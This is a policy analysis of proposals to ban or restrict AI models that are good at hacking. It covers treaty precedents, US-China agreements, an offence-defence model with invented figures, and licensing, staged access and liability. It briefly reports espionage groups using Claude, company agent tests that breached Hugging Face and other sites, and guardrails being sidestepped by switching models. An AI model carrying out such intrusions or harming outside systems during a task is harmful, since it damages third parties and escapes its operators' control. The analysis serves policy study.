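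Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they can count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and cannot be copied. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while under inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and the treaty is probably part of the reason. A ban can therefore be worth having even if a few states evade it. But evasion could undermine an AI ban more easily than a nuclear one, because everyone can get a model once its weights are published.

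The ban on biological weapons is a more discouraging precedent. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, much as a model that fixes code can also attack it. The 1972 convention does not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

### Copies and imitations

Inspecting data centres would do nothing about copies of K3 or GLM-5.2. People can also improve these models after downloading them, by training them further or building better scaffolds, so a ban on new models would not keep attackers' abilities at their present level.

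The size of the best open models gives governments some control. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter in which an association of technology start-ups points out that most people will therefore use such a model through a cloud company, which can verify its customers and log what they do. A criminal group could still look for a careless provider, and a hostile state could buy its own chips.

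Developers can also imitate a closed model without its weights by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy American abilities this way without breaking into any military system. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so weak at exploits. Filters on the public versions of closed models may block most answers about exploits and leave an imitator little to learn from, though the test scores can't confirm this.

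Distillation is a much better argument against relying on one country's restrictions than against a worldwide ban, because an imitator needs a stronger model to copy and nobody would offer one if the ban held.

### Why states might refuse

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. That required only the sellers to agree, but a worldwide ban would also need the consent of the states it was meant to restrain, many of which want hacking tools.

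Sarin (2026), in *Anarchy in the AI Arms Race*, cites the FBI as saying that China's hacking programme is larger than those of all other major nations combined. The FBI is not a neutral judge of China, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the hacking involves AI. But Anthropic has reported more specific cases, in which it linked groups that used Claude for espionage to the Chinese and Russian states.

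American agencies want the strongest models too. Parts of the NSA were using Mythos 5 until the June export order cut them off. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a January memorandum in which the Secretary of Defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The quoted passages concern military AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of demand for hacking tools.

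Secrecy makes restraint even harder, because a government can use a model to break into foreign networks without revealing that the model exists. If two governments suspect each other of keeping such a model, neither has much reason to give up its own.

China has a further reason to object, since a halt now would preserve the American lead. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and thought Chinese developers might need to speed up.

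That attitude could change as Chinese models improve. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Thorbecke writes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. A serious attack on Chinese companies by someone using a Chinese open model might do more to persuade the Chinese government than any American argument.

### What the United States and China have agreed

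China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, though Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

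US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A ban on dangerous abilities would need shared testing methods. But a fuller text of the same story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that President Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

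Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

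None of the published terms limits what either country may build or release. A military hacking operation run mostly by agents would presumably satisfy the November understanding if an officer approved it, just as the operators of the September 2025 espionage campaign approved each important step. The incident channel is more useful. If a test in one country led to an attack on a hospital in the other, as tests in July led to attacks on Hugging Face and others, a quick explanation could stop the victim's government from treating it as an act of war. Using the channel would also give officials some practice at sharing facts about AI failures, which any stricter agreement would require.

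### Responding to a breach

The United States and China could each punish the other for breaking a ban. The United States can restrict exports of advanced chips, and China can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. China did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The threat of such restrictions could support a treaty, but both governments already use them in trade disputes, so neither would have much left to threaten the other with.

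The record of chip controls is mixed. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have still produced the leading open-weight models, though they might have produced better ones without the controls. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. If that happens, the threat to withhold chips will no longer be effective.

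Sanctions would also come too late if a developer had already published the weights. Inspectors would have to discover a forbidden training run while it was under way, and governments would have to act within weeks. After agreeing to hold talks, Washington and Beijing took four months to agree on a channel for incidents.

### What dependent states fear

Most countries train no frontier models and rely on those of the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as being "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence". A ban that did not hold everywhere could put these countries in that position, since their hospitals and power companies would obey it while criminals and foreign intelligence services would not.

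For these countries, open-weight models are insurance against a repeat of June 2026. China could reduce that protection by restricting its companies' future models, and the United States could also interfere. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing officials for the opposite. Companies on both sides had money at stake, because open models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and create business for companies that sell chips and cloud services.

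Smaller states might still accept a ban if it also bound the two leaders, the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states seek published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and remedies. A treaty could include all of these, but smaller states would also want inspections of both countries' military data centres, where a forbidden hacking model would be most useful and easiest to conceal. Without such inspections, the treaty would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members have complained about that promise for more than 50 years.

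## Whether a prohibition would do more good than harm

Governments might be able to enforce a ban and still be wrong to impose one. The argument for prohibiting models that are good at hacking has three premises:

1. The capability helps attackers more than defenders.
2. A ban would keep it from many attackers who would otherwise have it.
3. Defenders and ordinary programmers would lose less from the ban than it would save in harm from attacks.

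The third premise would be enough on its own, because it compares total harms with total benefits, but it is hard to believe without the other two.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Attackers seem to have an easier job than defenders, because they need only one way in and defenders have to close all of them. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November.

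The best reply comes from research on the *offence-defence balance*, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In their model of the search for zero-days, a piece of software has $N$ flaws, of which attackers find $A$ at random and defenders find $D$. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so on average they end up with

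$$A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

Suppose the software has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, attackers get 9 that defenders missed. If each finds 50, attackers get 25. If each finds 90, attackers get 9 again, and if both sides find everything, they get none. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but helps defenders once they have found most of the flaws.

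The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole border. They don't expect it in every kind of conflict. For example, some missile interceptors will always miss, so adding missiles on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker.

They thought automated searches for flaws could favour defenders in the long run but called the short-term effect ambiguous. Similar tools may find the same flaws, as the many duplicates among Anthropic's reports suggest, and this would help defenders from the start.

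Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the world's software, so it is hard to tell whether further searching helps attackers or defenders. The answer probably differs between programs. Little may be left to find in curl, for example, while Anthropic's overall list of possible flaws was still growing in November.

Defenders also have to find old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little programming knowledge are using AI to write software, some of which ends up in companies' systems. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more hopeful. He writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is training models to produce extremely secure code, and that models' skill at mathematical proof could be used to verify that software is secure.

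Even then, Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. If a firm never scans its own website, a better scanner helps only the people attacking it.

Some technologies may favour attackers however much defenders invest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, in which even a very good protein model may not lead to a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Software is more favourable to defenders, because whoever finds a flaw usually learns enough to start fixing it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who thought that publishing source code helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts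 programmers to fix them.

Once attackers have found a flaw and entered a network, their success depends mostly on whether defenders notice them in time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this as a race between detecting an intruder and getting past each defence, and finds that the risk of a breach is very sensitive to the two sides' relative speed. Defenders can slow attackers down by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts. Attackers also often have to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, which limits what they gain from a faster AI agent.

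*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts the value of asking which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable for most policies, but a ban takes the tool away from both sides, so its supporters need to show that attackers would lose more than defenders.

### How repair time changes the answer

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice, the flaw stays useful until someone repairs it. A small extension of the model, which uses only invented numbers, shows how much this delay matters.

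Suppose that attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of $a$ times a year, that defenders find it at a rate of $d$, and that a repair takes $T$ years from the day defenders find it. The flaw never helps attackers if two things happen. Defenders have to find it first, which has a probability of $d/(a+d)$, and attackers then have to miss it throughout the repair, which has a probability of $e^{-aT}$. The chance that attackers find the flaw before defenders have repaired it is therefore

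$$1 - \frac{d}{a+d}\,e^{-aT}$$

Suppose that without strong models, attackers and defenders would each take a year on average to find a given flaw. Suppose also that with these models, attackers search 4 times as fast and defenders 12 times as fast, because defenders have the source code and more computing power.

| Who has strong models | Repair takes a week | Repair takes a month | Repair takes six months |
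|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (everyone obeys a ban) | 51% | 54% | 70% |
| Everyone (wide access) | 31% | 46% | 90% |
| Only defenders (restricted access that works) | 9% | 15% | 44% |
| Only attackers (a ban that they evade) | 81% | 86% | 97% |

Wide access makes defenders more likely to find a flaw first, but it also lets attackers find flaws awaiting repair four times as quickly. When repairs take a week, wide access cuts the attackers' chance of finding a flaw before it is repaired from 51 to 31 percent, but when repairs take six months, it raises that chance from 70 to 90 percent. With these numbers, the two effects cancel out when repairs take about seven weeks. At 90 days, the usual deadline for disclosure, attackers would have a 72 percent chance with wide access and a 61 percent chance under a ban that everyone obeyed.

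The result depends on defenders speeding up more than attackers. If models made both sides four times as fast, wide access would not beat a ban that everyone obeyed, however quick the repairs were. But a ban that only defenders obeyed would be the worst policy at every repair time in the table.

The model leaves out some advantages on each side. Besides preventing some attacks, a ban delays others, and victims benefit from the delay. Language models can also write patches, so wide access might shorten repairs too. The model also treats a repair as complete for everyone at once, although attackers can use a published fix to target people who have not installed it.

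### Whether a ban would reach attackers

Several of the worst recorded attacks relied on commercial models that a ban could have prevented. The Chinese espionage group of 2025 and the ShinyHunters affiliates of 2026 both used Claude. Few criminal groups could train a comparable model themselves. A ban on stronger models would also limit unskilled attackers to today's tools, which defenders can study and prepare for.

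Attackers can already download models that are only months behind the best closed ones, and better scaffolds make those models more dangerous. Riegler and colleagues report that AgentFlow, a program that automatically improves scaffolds, used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which were critical.

AgentFlow needed 192 graphics chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $65,000. A government or a rich ransomware gang could easily pay this, but most petty criminals could not. A ban on better models might therefore hold back the least capable attackers for a while but do much less against those who cause the greatest harm.

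Two other analyses cast doubt on whether restrictions can keep useful tools from attackers. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models are capable enough to help them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that malicious actors will have frontier models that can find unknown vulnerabilities in the near term, and therefore recommends that organisations prioritise monitoring and fast repairs. A ban could still help, since attackers with a useful model could do more damage with a better one. But both analyses suggest that the benefit would be smaller than the difference between attackers having the best closed model and having no model at all.

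### What defenders and programmers would lose

Supporters of a ban can argue that ordinary programmers would lose little, because they could keep the models they already have. A single attack that shuts down a group of hospitals might do more harm than slowing down many software projects. But if a model's hacking skill comes largely from its programming skill, a ban would also stop companies from building better programming models, and the loss would grow each year. Defenders would lose future tools for finding software flaws, while attackers can already search the same software with existing tools.

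The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what defenders could lose under a prohibition. According to CEPA, the company turned to a Chinese open model to help contain the intrusion after safety guardrails on other models got in the way. This is stronger evidence against filters that block defenders in an emergency than against a ban on building such models, because a ban might also have prevented the attack.

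In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), AI security researcher Joshua Saxe argues more broadly that restrictions leave defenders worse off. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more graphics chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt something new.

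Saxe concludes that companies should offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, although he accepts that this would help some attackers. He fears that democracies will otherwise run Chinese models with access to their servers, giving the Chinese government a way to interfere. He considers that danger much greater than attackers' use of open American models, but he does not estimate the size of either.

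Saxe's account of who gains is incomplete. Expert attackers may gain little, but the trials and agent tests suggest AI can help less-skilled people a great deal, and there are many more of them. Several groups also relied heavily on closed models and stole data before they were stopped, though Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on these models, where companies can watch and block them. He wrote in July that "the sky is not falling", two months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November.

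Saxe's argument about adoption has held up better, because the autumn's attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. He wants defenders to use AI to fix these, including out-of-date software, exposed administrator pages and accounts with too many permissions. Restricting models wouldn't remove such weaknesses, and making models available helps only if somebody uses them for this work.

### The case for a ban or a pause

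The best-known calls for a pause are about AI in general. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used an open letter to ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

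Much of the same reasoning applies to hacking. Waiting too long is an easier mistake to correct than releasing a model that nobody can recall. Supporters of a pause also put the burden of proof on the developer. They can point to the summer's incidents, in which companies discovered what their models would do only after the models had attacked someone. The example above also gives them some support, because as long as repairs are slow, a ban that everyone obeyed would be safer than wide access.

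A pause helps only if people use the time to fix flaws. Between May and November, maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported at a rate that would clear only about an eighth of the backlog in a six-month pause. Repairs would have to be much faster for a pause to help, and governments could pay for faster repairs without a pause.

People also disagree about what the summer's breaches show. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, blame the companies whose tests led to breaches of Hugging Face, the Australian healthcare system's website and others. They say the companies neglected basic, long-established security practices that could have prevented the breaches. If so, a ban would be a needlessly drastic way to prevent the same accidents. Supporters of a ban can answer that future models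 may be harder to contain.

### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI argues that defenders have a short time to get ahead. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls this the "defender's window" and describes it as a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders have this advantage because they can give agents direct access to their own code and can use frontier models, while attackers have only weaker open-weight ones.

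OpenAI has some evidence that a well-staffed organisation can use this time. It assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and on the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. Its agents wrote the patches, and the company had to undo only 0.53 percent of fixes. But it also found that some patches its engineers had accepted were not running on all of its machines. If OpenAI has this problem, a water company with two IT staff will surely have it too.

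Nobody has measured the size of the window. OpenAI illustrates it with a chart of rising capabilities, but *Defense Factory*, the Japanese version of the page, states that the curves are neither measurements nor forecasts. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to tell every organisation to start using AI for security immediately, although Brockman suggests considering competitors' products too.

If defenders have a window before attackers get comparable models, it is a better argument for restricted access than for a ban, because defenders need a model that attackers lack. A pause that applied only to the leading American companies would close the window sooner, since open-weight developers would catch up while defenders' tools did not improve. A pause that also covered open-weight developers would avoid this, but it would need an agreement between the United States and China, and neither government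 has shown much interest in one.

In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the first head of Britain's NCSC, criticises AI companies for advancing quickly and then writing letters that ask others to deal with the consequences. He had in mind *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which OpenAI published in August with more than 100 other organisations. The letter does give AI companies duties of their own, including funding and hands-on help for defenders, but it is an appeal and does not bind its signatories.

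### Duties for whoever builds the system

Riegler and colleagues' small model found almost nothing without its scaffold, the tools built around it. They want the duty to assess an AI system to fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do, and this is often the person who builds the scaffold.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, deployers, distributors and importers. Someone who combines an open model with attack tools may not clearly belong to any of these groups. Riegler and colleagues also cite research by Cobbe and others, who found that each company in an AI supply chain knows little about the chain beyond its immediate partners. The model's developer may know nothing about the finished tool, and the company that uses the tool may know little about the model.

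The proposal fits the OpenAI incident well, because OpenAI built both the models and the test. It would also have applied to the developer of ARTEX, who might have reconsidered posting the program if the law had required an assessment first. But a criminal who builds a private scaffold would ignore the duty, and a volunteer who writes penetration-testing software might find it too expensive. Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting access to models is still necessary, and propose system-level duties in addition.

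### Narrower options

A government that rejects a complete ban has several other options, which need weaker assumptions:

| Option | Premises it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the capability | Attackers gain more; the ban reaches them; defenders and programmers lose less than it saves | Hits programming and defence; leaves existing models in use |
| Ban purpose-built attack models | Attackers gain more from these particular models and cannot easily replace them | General models with good scaffolds can do the same work |
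| License releases | The regulator can identify models that help attackers more, and attackers have no equal alternative | Misses internal use unless the licence covers it |
| Stage access | Defenders gain more if they get the model first, and attackers must wait long enough for repairs | Small defenders come last |
| Impose liability | None of the three; responsible parties must be identifiable and respond to the cost | Little effect on criminals |
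| Pay for repair | None of the three; someone must do the work and install the fixes | Cannot protect people who never update |

A ban on purpose-built attack models would cover, for example, an open-weight model that someone retrained on exploits in order to sell it to criminals. Defenders would lose little if the ban exempted models that companies build for authorised testers, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. Criminal law already covers some of these sales, so a ban would help mainly with models whose makers cannot be proved to have a criminal purpose. A regulator would also find it hardest to tell attack tools from testing tools in those cases.

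Licensing lets a government judge each model separately. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal close to licensing, would have agencies publish hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies to check that safeguards matched each level. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think outsiders can verify and audit limits on development and deployment.

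The comparison with biological laboratories is limited, because a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous when someone else has a copy, whereas withholding a model does little good once attackers have an equal one. Licensing releases would also leave out models that companies use only internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses, and the events of July support this argument.

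*Staged access* gives the model to trusted defenders before everyone else. It did best in the invented example, leaving attackers only a 9 percent chance of finding a flaw in time if repairs took a week. Choosing how many defenders to include is difficult because a short list makes leaks less likely but leaves more systems unrepaired. In May, Anthropic was letting about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI took a more open approach, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

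OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) proposes widening access as trust and safeguards improve. That seems sensible, but access should also depend on how quickly flaws are repaired, since Anthropic's nine-week head start was far too short for most open-source maintainers.

Liability would make companies pay for harm that their agents cause. It works even if AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, because a company can be careless with a technology that does more good than harm. Ciaran Martin asks AI companies to propose a realistic framework of legal accountability for what agents do online. Such a framework could have made OpenAI and Meta more careful about isolating their tests. It would be much less useful against the autumn's attackers, who were already breaking the law.

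Paying for software repair is the safest choice because it helps whether models turn out to favour attackers or defenders, and whether or not a ban would work. The CyberScoop opinion piece *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argues that AI companies can write patches but only the government can build a long-term defence strategy.

Companies have begun to offer help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, is meant for organisations that cannot afford the company's security tools, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. OpenAI values the programme at $1 billion, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that it consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. Credits can help an organisation find more flaws and draft patches, but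 they cannot be used to pay a volunteer maintainer to review those patches or a technician to install them at a water plant that has to keep running.
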